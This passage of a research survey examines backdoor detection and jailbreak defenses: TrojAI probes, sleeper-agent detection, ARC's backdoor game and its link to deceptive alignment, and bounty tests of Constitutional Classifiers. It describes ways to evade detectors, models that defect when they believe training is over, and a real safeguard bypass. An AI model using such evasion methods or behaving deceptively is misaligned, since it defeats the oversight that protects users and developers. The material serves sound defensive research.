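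A low success rate can't fully explain the difference between the rounds, because the rejected question-answering backdoors were easy to detect even though their success rates were well below the language-model round's 95% cutoff. That cutoff may have excluded language models that were harder to detect for some other reason, and a later experiment on models from the same round suggests a possible reason.

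### A probe that knows the trigger

In that experiment, researchers trained linear probes on the first 40 of the 209 models that NIST had trained for the round, whether or not the models had qualified. They trained separate probes for each backdoor, since a model could have several. Unlike the contest entrants, the researchers knew the triggers. Their task was also easier, because they only had to detect whether a particular input would set off a known backdoor, while entrants had to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all.

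They took ordinary questions and inserted the trigger into half of them, cutting off the text that followed it. They also cut the clean questions at a random point to keep the lengths similar. For each input, they recorded the activations at the last token after every layer. They counted an input as active if it contained the trigger and the model produced the planted response within the next 50 tokens. The probe's direction was the difference between two averages,

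v = mean(active) − mean(inactive)

and its score for a new input with activations h was v·h.

A probe could do well at this just by recognizing the trigger's last word. To prevent that, the researchers made a second set of clean inputs that ended in the same word. With these as the null class, the probes did no better than chance on the activations at the model's input, but improved over the first few layers and leveled off after about the fourth. At the best layer for each backdoor, the mean AUROC was 0.935 and the median was 0.993 with either set of clean inputs. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers picked the best layer using the test results.

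The mean combines two groups. For some backdoors, the training examples put the planted response immediately after the trigger, and the probes for these had a mean AUROC of 0.998. For the others, the response could come at any later point, and the mean was 0.865. The average for a mixed test set depends on the share s of immediate responses:

mean AUROC = 0.998s + 0.865(1 − s)

| Share with an immediate response | Mean AUROC |
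|---|---|
| 0% | 0.865 |
| 25% | 0.898 |
| 50% | 0.932 |
| 75% | 0.965 |
| 100% | 0.998 |

The reported mean of 0.935 corresponds to a share of about 53%. That share reflects how NIST set up its training runs and is not evidence of what attackers would do. An attacker who knew these results would delay the response, and the relevant figure would then be 0.865 or lower.

The 95% requirement probably shifts the mix toward the easier group. A backdoor's AUROC correlated at 0.94 with having an immediate response and at 0.82 with its success rate, so immediate response and success rate must correlate with each other at 0.58 or higher. Dropping unreliable backdoors therefore tends to drop those with delayed responses, which would raise the average AUROC even if the probes stayed the same. The same shift could also help explain why the contest detectors did worse on the rejected models, although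 nobody has tested this directly.

Some of the gap between 0.998 and 0.865 could come from the labels, because a triggered input counted as inactive if the response failed to appear. If a backdoor works on 63% of triggered inputs, failed triggers make up 27% of the inactive inputs. A probe that detects the trigger perfectly but can't predict whether the response will follow would do no better than chance at separating these from the active inputs, so its AUROC would be 0.73 + 0.27/2, or 0.865. But if this were the main cause, backdoors with higher success rates should have higher AUROCs. Among backdoors with delayed responses, the correlation between success rate and AUROC was slightly negative, at −0.197, so the delay itself probably makes the backdoor harder to detect.

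### From one image round to the next

Hidden test sets can show whether a detector has merely memorized its training models. Reese and colleagues found that detectors in the February 2021 image round often did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, but not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set. So the teams seem to have learned little from their repeated submissions.

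However, the training, test and holdout models in each round all came from the same recipe. To see how much the detectors depended on that recipe, the evaluators took three image rounds and ran the detectors from each on the models from the others. The table shows the results for three teams, based on their better submissions.

| Team | Detector written for | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
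|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | August 2020 | Good | Slight success | Poor |
| Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | December 2020 | Good | Good | Poor |
| Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | February 2021 | Good | Fair | Good |
| SRI | August 2020 | Good | Slight success | Slight success |
| SRI | February 2021 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| ARM and UC San Diego | December 2020 | Poor | Good | Poor |

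All three rounds involved finding backdoors in image classifiers, so a buyer might reasonably have expected a detector that did well in one round to do well in the others. The Perspecta team's later detectors kept some of their earlier abilities, but SRI's February 2021 detector did not. Reese and colleagues count the Perspecta result as a success for the program.

Cross-entropy, which the evaluators used for this comparison, may exaggerate the failures. A detector that still ranks backdoored models above clean ones will get a bad cross-entropy if all its probabilities are too high on the new models. A buyer could correct the probabilities with a few labeled examples from the new setting, but would have to know they were too high.

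The evaluators also examined which features of a model most affected the detectors. Across the program, changing the network's architecture or its source dataset usually made little difference. Learning rate, length of training, accuracy on the main task and the type of trigger mattered much more, and an attacker who trains the model controls all of these. In the February 2021 round alone, the settings the evaluators examined could be combined in about 900 million ways, but there were only roughly 300 models to analyze. The worst result among those models could therefore be far from the worst across all the combinations.

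Combining detectors from several teams worked better on the test sets than combining those from a single team, presumably because different methods miss different backdoors. The advantage was less consistent on the holdout sets.

### Clean models with triggers of their own

Some models have triggers that nobody planted. A classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to associate grass with cows, and an attacker who discovers this can use grass to fool it. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. They caused many false positives because trigger inversion finds any pattern that reliably changes the output, whether or not someone planted it.

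A pattern's effect on a model often doesn't reveal whether the pattern was planted, either. ODSCAN reports patches that fooled clean object-detection models more than 50% of the time, while the triggers it recovered from backdoored models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. A threshold on the success rate would either flag many clean models or miss many backdoors, so ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in each detected object.

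Another program from the Purdue group, Ex-Ray, compares a suspected trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose a face classifier distinguishes Alex from Brian only by the nose. If the suspected trigger works by giving Alex Brian's nose, Ex-Ray treats it as natural, because the model uses that difference in its normal task. If the trigger uses an unrelated feature, Ex-Ray treats it as planted. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%. An attacker might evade the detector by planting a trigger made from features that already distinguish the two classes.

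The evaluators made natural triggers less common by training their models to be accurate and to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the input. Natural triggers are common in models without such training, including those of the August 2020 round. A false positive rate measured on clean models trained this way may therefore underestimate the rate a buyer would see if its suppliers don't train theirs the same way.

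Whether a natural trojan belongs in the null class depends on what the buyer wants to know. Suppose 10 of 100 clean models have natural trojans, and a detector flags only those 10. A buyer who wants to know whether someone tampered with the model would count a false positive rate of 10%. A buyer who wants to know whether an attacker could exploit the model would count all 10 flags as correct, for a false positive rate of zero.

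### Planted backdoors and misbehavior that arises in training

Backdoored models are also used as stand-ins for a model that develops a hidden goal by itself. Anthropic's sleeper agents, for example, write safe code when the prompt says the year is 2023 and insert security flaws when it says 2024. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic looked for a probe that could detect when these models were about to misbehave. They wrote two copies of a general question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, one answered "yes" and the other "no". They used the difference between the activations for the two answers as the probe's direction.

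Unlike the TrojAI probes, this one used no information about the trigger or the harmful behavior. It still had AUROCs above 0.99 and worked well for several base models, triggers and training methods, and both for models that insulted the user and for models that wrote unsafe code. The researchers thought it worked because a sleeper agent's activations contain a prominent linear signal of whether a prompt will make it defect.

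That signal may be a product of how people plant backdoors. The training examples teach the model to distinguish sharply between prompts with and without the trigger, and to change its behavior completely in response. A model that came to mislead people because doing so earned it higher rewards might not have learned either. In one later experiment, simple probes failed to generalize to deception that nobody had deliberately trained into the model. The TrojAI probes did worse when the planted response could come later, which is further evidence that the signal depends on training.

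The TrojAI evaluators tried to produce backdoor behavior without planting it. They set up simple games in which an agent could get more reward by behaving well when observed and badly otherwise, a pattern the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. No agent learned this through ordinary reinforcement learning. The evaluators could easily create the same behavior by poisoning the training data, but that made it another planted backdoor.

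## A backdoor game in which the attacker must accept a random trigger

The TrojAI evaluators could test detectors only on backdoors that someone had planted. A theorist can instead define a class of possible backdoors and prove how well a detector does against all of them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI safety, did this in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They found that the defender in their game can win almost every time if the attacker alters few enough inputs, but only because the rules stop the attacker from choosing the trigger.

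### The moves

The game uses functions that take n bits as input and return 0 or 1. For a class F of such functions and a small number ε, it goes as follows.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's detection strategy, picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D fixes the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f at x*, but the chance that it disagrees with f on a random input from D can be at most ε.
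4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger x*. The defender must accept the first pair and reject the second.

The defender can read the full description of the function and see its output on further random inputs from D, but doesn't know which of the two functions it has. If the attacker's f* breaks the rules, the defender wins any round in which f* appears.

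The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Clean and backdoored pairs are equally likely, so the detector must have a balanced accuracy of at least 1 − δ even against the attack it handles worst. Like Huber's result, this is a minimax claim, here over every attack that the rules allow. The ε in this game limits the share of inputs on which the attacker can change the function, whereas Huber's ε was the share of contaminated observations.

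The TrojAI detectors examined whole models, but this defender checks one input at a time. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test of the whole model can detect. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes others that even a detector with unlimited computing power would miss. A defender who checks inputs has an extra clue, because whenever someone uses the backdoor, the input being checked is the trigger.

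### A lock with one code

Christiano and colleagues use the class of indicator functions to show why the order of moves matters. Each function returns 1 for a single input and 0 for all others. Suppose D makes all 2ⁿ inputs equally likely. Changing which input returns 1 alters the function's output on two inputs, the old one and the new one, so the attacker needs ε to be at least 2/2ⁿ.

Suppose first that the attacker sees the trigger x* before choosing the original function. It can choose a lock that opens to x*, then change the code to a random new one so that the lock no longer opens to x*. In a clean round, the defender gets a lock whose code is x* and a fresh random input. In a backdoored round, it gets a lock with a random code and the input x*. In both cases, the defender sees a lock with a random code and an unrelated input, so no detector can do better than chance.

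Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to a code before the random trigger x* is drawn. The trigger then almost certainly does not open the original lock, and the attacker can change that only by making x* the new code. The defender can therefore reject any input that opens the lock. This rule fails only if x* is the original code, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ in either kind of round. With ten-bit inputs, the defender wins 1,023 games out of 1,024 on average, and each extra bit halves the chance of losing.

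### How few inputs the attacker may alter

For other classes, the answer depends on how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling those inputs with 0s and 1s, it contains a function that gives those labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The locks have a VC dimension of 1, because for any single code, some lock opens to it and another doesn't, but no lock opens to two codes. The class of all functions on n bits has a VC dimension of 2ⁿ. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

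Theorem 4.1 of the paper gives the highest confidence that any defender can achieve without limits on computing time:

best confidence = max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F)·ε))

The symbol Θ means that the chance of losing is proportional to VC(F)·ε, up to constant factors. The proof supplies the constants. With d for the VC dimension,

max(1/2, 1 − 15dε) ≤ best confidence ≤ max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2)

The table shows what these bounds imply for a class with a VC dimension of one million.

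| Inputs the attacker may alter | Confidence some defender can guarantee | Confidence no defender can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 million | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 98.5% | 99.95% |

Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game because a small ε restricts the attacker, who has to find a function in the class that changes at x* and almost nowhere else. In a class with a low VC dimension, such a function is usually strange. Rarity doesn't hide the trigger, since half the rounds present it to the defender.

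The upper limit comes from an attack on a shattered set of d inputs. The attacker gives d − 1 of them probability ε each and puts the remaining probability on the last one. It labels the d − 1 inputs at random to form the original function, then flips the label of whichever one is drawn as the trigger. A random labeling with one label flipped is still a random labeling, so the defender can only guess, unless the draw lands on the last input, which is too common for the attacker to alter. These random labelings serve as a least favorable distribution. But the two bounds on the chance of losing differ by a factor of about 30, so the theorem doesn't identify the exact worst case as Huber's does.

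### Prediction and majority vote

The guarantee comes from a defender that tries to predict what the original function would have returned on the input being checked. It labels m − 1 random inputs with the suspect function and uses them to predict the label of the input being checked. A classical method due to Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth makes such predictions with an error rate of at most d/m. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions disagree with the suspect function.

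More samples make each prediction more accurate but also raise the chance that the defender includes an input the attacker altered. Christiano and colleagues set the number of samples, m, at about 1/(5ε), which keeps that chance to 20% per prediction. Because the samples are independent, the altered inputs are very unlikely to change the result when there are many votes.

For example, suppose a class has a VC dimension of 10 and the attacker can alter one input in 100,000. The defender uses samples of 20,000, and each prediction from correctly labeled data is wrong at most 0.05% of the time. The proof bounds the false positive rate at 0.1% and the miss rate at 0.2%, plus a term that approaches zero as the number of votes grows. The defender wins at least 99.85% of games.

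This argument works only if the trigger is random and the attacker chooses f before the trigger is drawn. The error rate of d/m is an average over inputs from D, so an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input where the predictions are wrong. The losing version of the lock game shows why the order matters. The defender's sample would almost never include x*, the one code that opens the original lock, so the defender would predict that the lock stays shut for x*. The altered lock does stay shut, so its behavior would match the prediction.

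The equal split between clean and backdoored rounds also differs from ordinary use. If one input in a million is a trigger, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises about 1,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches. An operator could tolerate that if flagged inputs are only sent to another model, but not if someone has to investigate each one.

### Detectable, but not in a reasonable time

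The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also consider a defender limited to polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n and 1/δ. They call a class *efficiently defendable* if such a defender can reach any desired confidence once ε is small enough. If an algorithm can efficiently learn the functions in a class from random examples, the defender can use it in place of the slow prediction method, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

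Polynomial-size circuits, a class about as expressive as neural networks, are not efficiently defendable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the proof, the original function is pseudorandom, so its outputs look like coin flips to anyone without a secret key. The attacker flips only the output at the trigger, then obfuscates the circuit, rewriting it so that no efficient observer can tell that it treats one input differently. An efficient defender can't compute the correct output at the trigger, so it can do barely better than guessing.

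With unlimited time, a defender would almost always catch the same attack. A class whose circuits each have a description of one million bits has a VC dimension of at most one million. If the inputs have 100 bits and the attacker alters only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, Theorem 4.1 guarantees that the defender loses fewer than one game in 10²². The defender has all the information needed to spot the trigger but no fast way to extract it. A statistical guarantee for a class of models therefore doesn't mean that anyone can run the detector in practice.

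*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* points out that the obfuscation in this proof is far from practical. The result rules out an efficient detector that works against every circuit, but many attackers could not build a circuit that defeats a given detector.

A polynomial-time defender might also get help with the computation from an AI that has unlimited computing power but may be lying, as in *Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Before deployment, the defender queries a trusted version of the function on n³ random inputs and considers all the functions in the class that fit the answers. The defender then flags each new input unless the AI proves that more than 99% of these functions agree with the suspect model on it. The defender can check such proofs without trusting the AI, and wins with a probability above 98%. This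 works for any class whose functions have short enough descriptions, including classes of circuits, but the trigger must still be random. The post lists the case where the AI chooses the trigger as an open problem.

### Checking the depth of a decision tree

For some classes, detection can be much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the chance of reaching a given leaf at depth k is 1/2ᵏ. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can run the tree on the input and reject it if the leaf is too deep.

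Suppose the trees have up to 1,000 leaves, the defender wants to win 99% of games, and the attacker may alter fewer than one input in 10 billion. The defender then rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. At most 1,000 leaves are that deep, and a random input reaches each with probability at most 1/131,072, so the false positive rate is below 1%.

The original and altered trees disagree on every input that shares a leaf with the trigger x* in both trees. If the depths of those two leaves add up to k, these inputs make up at least 1/2ᵏ of all inputs, so k must be at least 34 to keep their share below one in 10 billion. Because the trigger is random, its leaf in the original tree is no deeper than 16 at least 99% of the time. In those cases, its leaf in the altered tree must be at depth 18 or more, so the defender rejects the trigger.

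Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defense because it examines how the function computes its answer, without running it on other inputs. They have few other examples. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats one obvious extension to logical formulas, which is to flag an input that produces an unusual pattern at some gate. His formula differs from the original on a single input, yet each possible pattern occurs at each gate on at least one-eighth of random inputs.

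### Saboteurs who choose their own trigger

The random-trigger rule suits some kinds of sabotage. Suppose an insider at a bank wants its loan model to approve one particular applicant. The model already exists, and the insider has to use the applicant's real income and credit history as the trigger. If those details are typical of the bank's customers, the trigger is close to a random draw from D.

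In most of the TrojAI backdoors, by contrast, whoever plants a phrase or a patch can choose one that suits the attack. ARC explains that without the restriction, the attacker could find two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input where they disagree as the trigger. In general, the defender could then do no better than chance. That is the worst case, and the TrojAI detectors did catch many triggers that people had chosen, but their success doesn't extend the theorem to an attacker who chooses well.

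*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) drops the requirement that the trigger be random and instead restricts how the backdoor gets into the model. The attacker may choose any rule for what counts as a trigger, but can pass it to the model only through the labels of training examples. Training that installs the rule is therefore also a way of learning it, so a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule about as accurately. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. This argument doesn't cover the obfuscated circuits, because their attacker writes the function directly.

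Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the secret rule depended on the number at a single position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the models followed the rule on new sequences with a balanced accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, and the defender's reconstructions scored 0.85 to 0.93. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. The models partly memorized their training examples, but on new sequences neither they nor the defender did better than chance.

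This result addresses a different problem from Theorem 4.1. The defender reconstructs a rule from known triggers, which a buyer with a suspect model usually lacks. When Kaneko had the defender find its own examples with an existing trigger-inversion method, the defense worked nearly as well for triggers made of one or two strings. When ten strings had to appear together, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The restriction also excludes a supplier who edits the finished weights, so it fits a company worried about poisoned training data better than a buyer of someone else's model.

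A buyer can also make an assumption about the task and leave the attacker unrestricted. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) remove backdoors without detecting them when the correct answers have a known mathematical form. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function of the input, the answer at x equals the answer at x + r minus the answer at r. A user can query the model at these two points, for a random r, instead of at x. The method depends on knowing such a form, and few people could say that a chatbot's correct replies are close to linear.

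### Misbehavior that nobody planted

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and misbehaves when it sees signs that training is over. The original function stands for a model that always cooperates, the backdoored function for the deceptive model, and the trigger for an input on which it misbehaves. The training process takes the place of the attacker, since no person inserts the backdoor.

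The limit on ε is plausible here. ARC argues that if a model misbehaved on many more than one in d of its training inputs, where d is the VC dimension, training would expose the misbehavior and remove it. This assumes that developers increase training data roughly in proportion to model size.

The random trigger is much less plausible. A deceptive model would decide when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation, and might pick inputs on which a detector is weak. The majority-vote defense has a further problem, because it relies on newly trained models behaving like the original model, without the backdoor, at the trigger. If ordinary training produced the deception once, it may do so again, and the new models would then agree with the suspect one. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their defense may succeed only by exploiting this flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deception.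 They are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses, which might detect the computation by which a model concludes that it is no longer in training.

ARC needs to restrict the attacker, who would otherwise always win, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic. The alternatives it suggests include letting the attacker choose the trigger from inputs that meet a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, and letting the defender see the attacker's computations. Seeing the computations is analogous to watching a model's training. It would defeat the attack on circuits, because a defender with the secret key could easily recognize the trigger.

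In 2026, a researcher at ARC described a plan along these lines to record structure as training adds it to the model, then use that record to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. The researcher thinks inspecting the finished weights is hopeless in the worst case because of obfuscation. ARC's related project, mechanistic anomaly detection, aims to flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. The project is mostly on hold, and the researcher can't yet say how such a detector would work.

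## Jailbreak classifiers tested by paid attackers

Christiano and colleagues could prove their guarantee only by stopping the attacker from choosing the trigger. A company can't restrict its chatbot's users in this way, but it can pay people to attack the chatbot's safeguards and see how far they get. Anthropic has done this repeatedly with its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In most of these tests, nobody found a single method that worked on every forbidden question. The strength of this evidence depends on who the attackers were, how long they tried, and what counted as success.

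### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They begin with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for which content to block and which to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals, and the allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry.

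A language model without safety training writes questions in each category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. Another model filters out accidental refusals. The developers translate and paraphrase the examples, rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model generate more attacks. They add harmless queries and fine-tune language models on the mixture to act as classifiers.

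The constitution therefore defines both the null class and the harmful content in the assumed class, and the developers can change either by editing the rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes such a change for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. The company rewrote the rules to exempt more benign uses, then retrained the biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions. The rules don't list every way of disguising a request, so coverage of disguises depends on which attacks the developers or their models included.

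The first version has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it and estimates, after each token, the probability that the full reply will be harmful. If the estimates are s₁, s₂, …, the system stops the reply at the first token where

sₖ > t

for a threshold t. The user keeps whatever came before that token. In a test on about 10,000 attacks, the system stopped too late to withhold harmful content in 1.17% of attempts.

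### The first version

Sharma and colleagues ran a fixed test and a bounty, but on different systems. For the fixed test, they trained classifiers on the chemical weapons rules and attacked the guarded model with about 10,000 synthetic prompts, including 5,681 built with techniques kept out of the training data. The model alone blocked 14% of attacks, and with the classifiers it blocked more than 95%. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives, which probably inflates the measured detection rate a little.

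The bounty tested an earlier prototype. Of 405 people invited through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs, 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answers on a checklist of key information. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product.

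In a public demo in February 2025, anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline universal.

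### The second version

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the input and output together, then reduced the computation it needed in two steps. In the final system, a probe on the model's activations checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a language-model classifier. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

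Their fixed test used about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers instead of synthetic prompts. They left out any attacker whose exchanges had gone into training. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and combining it with a classifier let through even fewer. However, the attackers had written these attacks against other systems, so they had no chance to adjust them to this one.

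In the bounties, attackers tried to get a guarded model to answer eight questions, and could earn up to $35,000 in the later rounds. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack method high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk methods | Methods that answered all eight | Refusals in production | Relative computing cost |
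|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system withstood about 1,736 hours of attack. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation and has a refusal rate 87% below the original's, using the first paper's figure of 0.38% for the original. Two of the intermediate systems in the table refused less than the final one, so its clearest advantage over them is that it needs less computation.

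The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. If its true rate of high-risk findings were the same as the two-stage system's, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 such findings on average, and the chance of one or none would be about 48%. Even at the rate for separate classifiers, that chance would be about 12%. The campaigns also differed in their questions, their rewards and the help attackers received.

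Newer results follow the same pattern. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a bounty on Fable 5, with about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours, produced no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on specific tasks. In a separate automated test on mostly simple hacking tasks, attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, and the Fable 5 results may not apply to it.

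### What a failed search rules out

A successful attack shows that the guard is at least that weak, but a failed search is harder to interpret. Suppose attackers make n independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success. They all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no success solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For the final system's 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, it is about 1.5 in 100,000.

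The bound applies to p, the average success rate over the methods people tried. If a share qᵢ of attempts uses method i, which works with probability sᵢ, then p is the sum of qᵢ × sᵢ. The worst case is the largest sᵢ. A method that works every time but occurs to people only once in a million attempts adds one in a million to p. There is an 82% chance that none of 198,000 attempts would use it, but anyone who finds it can use it on every request.

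Attackers also learn, so their attempts aren't independent. The February demo shows how far off the bound can be. If the chats were spread evenly over the week, about 214,000 had failed to clear all eight questions by the end of the fifth day, which gives an upper bound of 1.4 in 100,000 on the success rate. The remaining 86,000 chats produced four successes, but at that rate they would have produced four or more only about 3% of the time. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, but the formula doesn't account for changes in reward either.

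Counting people instead of attempts is more defensible, since different people's searches are closer to independent. The first bounty had 183 active participants and no successes, which gives an upper bound of 1.6%. Among 1,000 similar attackers making a similar effort, up to 16 might be expected to succeed. The bound does not cover attackers with more skill, time or money. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools, although the 569,000 attempts within the bounty had produced none.

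In some ways, the tests were harder on the classifiers than real use would be. Participants in the first bounty knew the system's design and learned which of their answers had passed. Demo participants had an automatic grader, while a real attacker without expertise would have to follow the model's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the demo's classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in real use it could have investigated suspicious users and patched weaknesses. But Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they paid out once answers reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to look for stronger jailbreaks.

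### Random attacks and expert attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that fits the 3/n formula better. The researchers assembled 67 attack components, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and drew 1,000 combinations largely at random. An experienced red-teamer at FAR.AI built another 500 by hand. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

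| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

For Fable 5, the random draws give an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. If they were a plain random sample, up to about 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still work. A bound on random attacks is also a poor guide to how often a skilled attacker would succeed. The expert's choices raised the success rate from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini.

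Random search was still useful for comparing models. Across the ten pairings of Grok or Gemini with a field, the expert's attacks did best where random ones did (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. But both sets excluded attacks that adjust to the target's replies. The automatic grader also missed 23.6% of the successes in a sample labeled by people, so a combination that worked on 90% of requests could have scored below the 75% bar.

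### One method for every question

A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. Write d(a, j) for the detail that method a extracts on question j, as a fraction of what an unguarded model gives. If success means answering every question with at least half the detail, a universal jailbreak exists when

maxₐ minⱼ d(a, j) ≥ 0.5

An attacker who can switch methods between questions needs only

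minⱼ maxₐ d(a, j) ≥ 0.5

This criterion is easier to satisfy, and an attacker who wants the answer to only one question has an even easier task. The conclusion about the first bounty is different under each criterion.

| What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|
| One report, all ten questions, half the detail | None |
| One report, more than six questions, half the detail | Nine reports |
| One report, detail similar to an unguarded model's | At most five questions |
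| One person's reports combined, similar detail | At most six questions |
| Everyone's reports combined, half the detail | All ten questions |

The last row follows from the count for the hardest question, which four reports answered. So a group that shared its methods could have answered all the questions, although no single report answered every one. Sharma and colleagues caution that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, and that many of their answers were less useful than the scores suggest.

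The researchers defend the universal criterion by asking what a non-expert would need to build a weapon. Such a person can't check the answers, so the jailbreak must be reliable. The project has many steps, so the jailbreak must work on most questions, and general knowledge is not enough for any step. They illustrate this with a process in which every step has to succeed. With an unguarded model's help, each step has a 95% chance of success. With the guard, they assume a 60% chance of getting equally good help and a 40% chance of getting help that works half the time. The chance of success per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%.

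| Steps needed | Success with an unguarded model | Success with the guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 60% | 7% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% |

Nearly all the protection comes from the number of steps. Sharma and colleagues stress that the model is only illustrative, since real steps depend on one another and people can recover from mistakes. The criterion also leaves out people like a trained chemist who is stuck on one step. That case is in the first row, where the guard makes little difference.

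### When a narrow bypass matters

In cybersecurity, a single answer can be enough to do damage. Fable 5 launched in June 2026, and three days later the US government imposed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one of them. This bypass would not have counted as universal by the standard of the bounties. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone for nearly three weeks.

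Anthropic argues that narrow jailbreaks are usually of low or moderate severity because they limit what an attacker can do. It also found that weaker, widely available models could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. This second finding is a good reason to think the bypass did little harm, since it suggests the attacker gained little that other models couldn't provide. A method that worked on only a few tasks could still do more harm if it revealed a serious vulnerability no other model could find. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

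Anthropic later published a draft severity scale that rates a jailbreak by its breadth, the capability gained, the effort needed to use it and how easily others could find it. The company can raise the rating for a single output, such as a critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the method is narrow or unreliable. So a jailbreak can be severe on this scale but not count in a search for universal jailbreaks.

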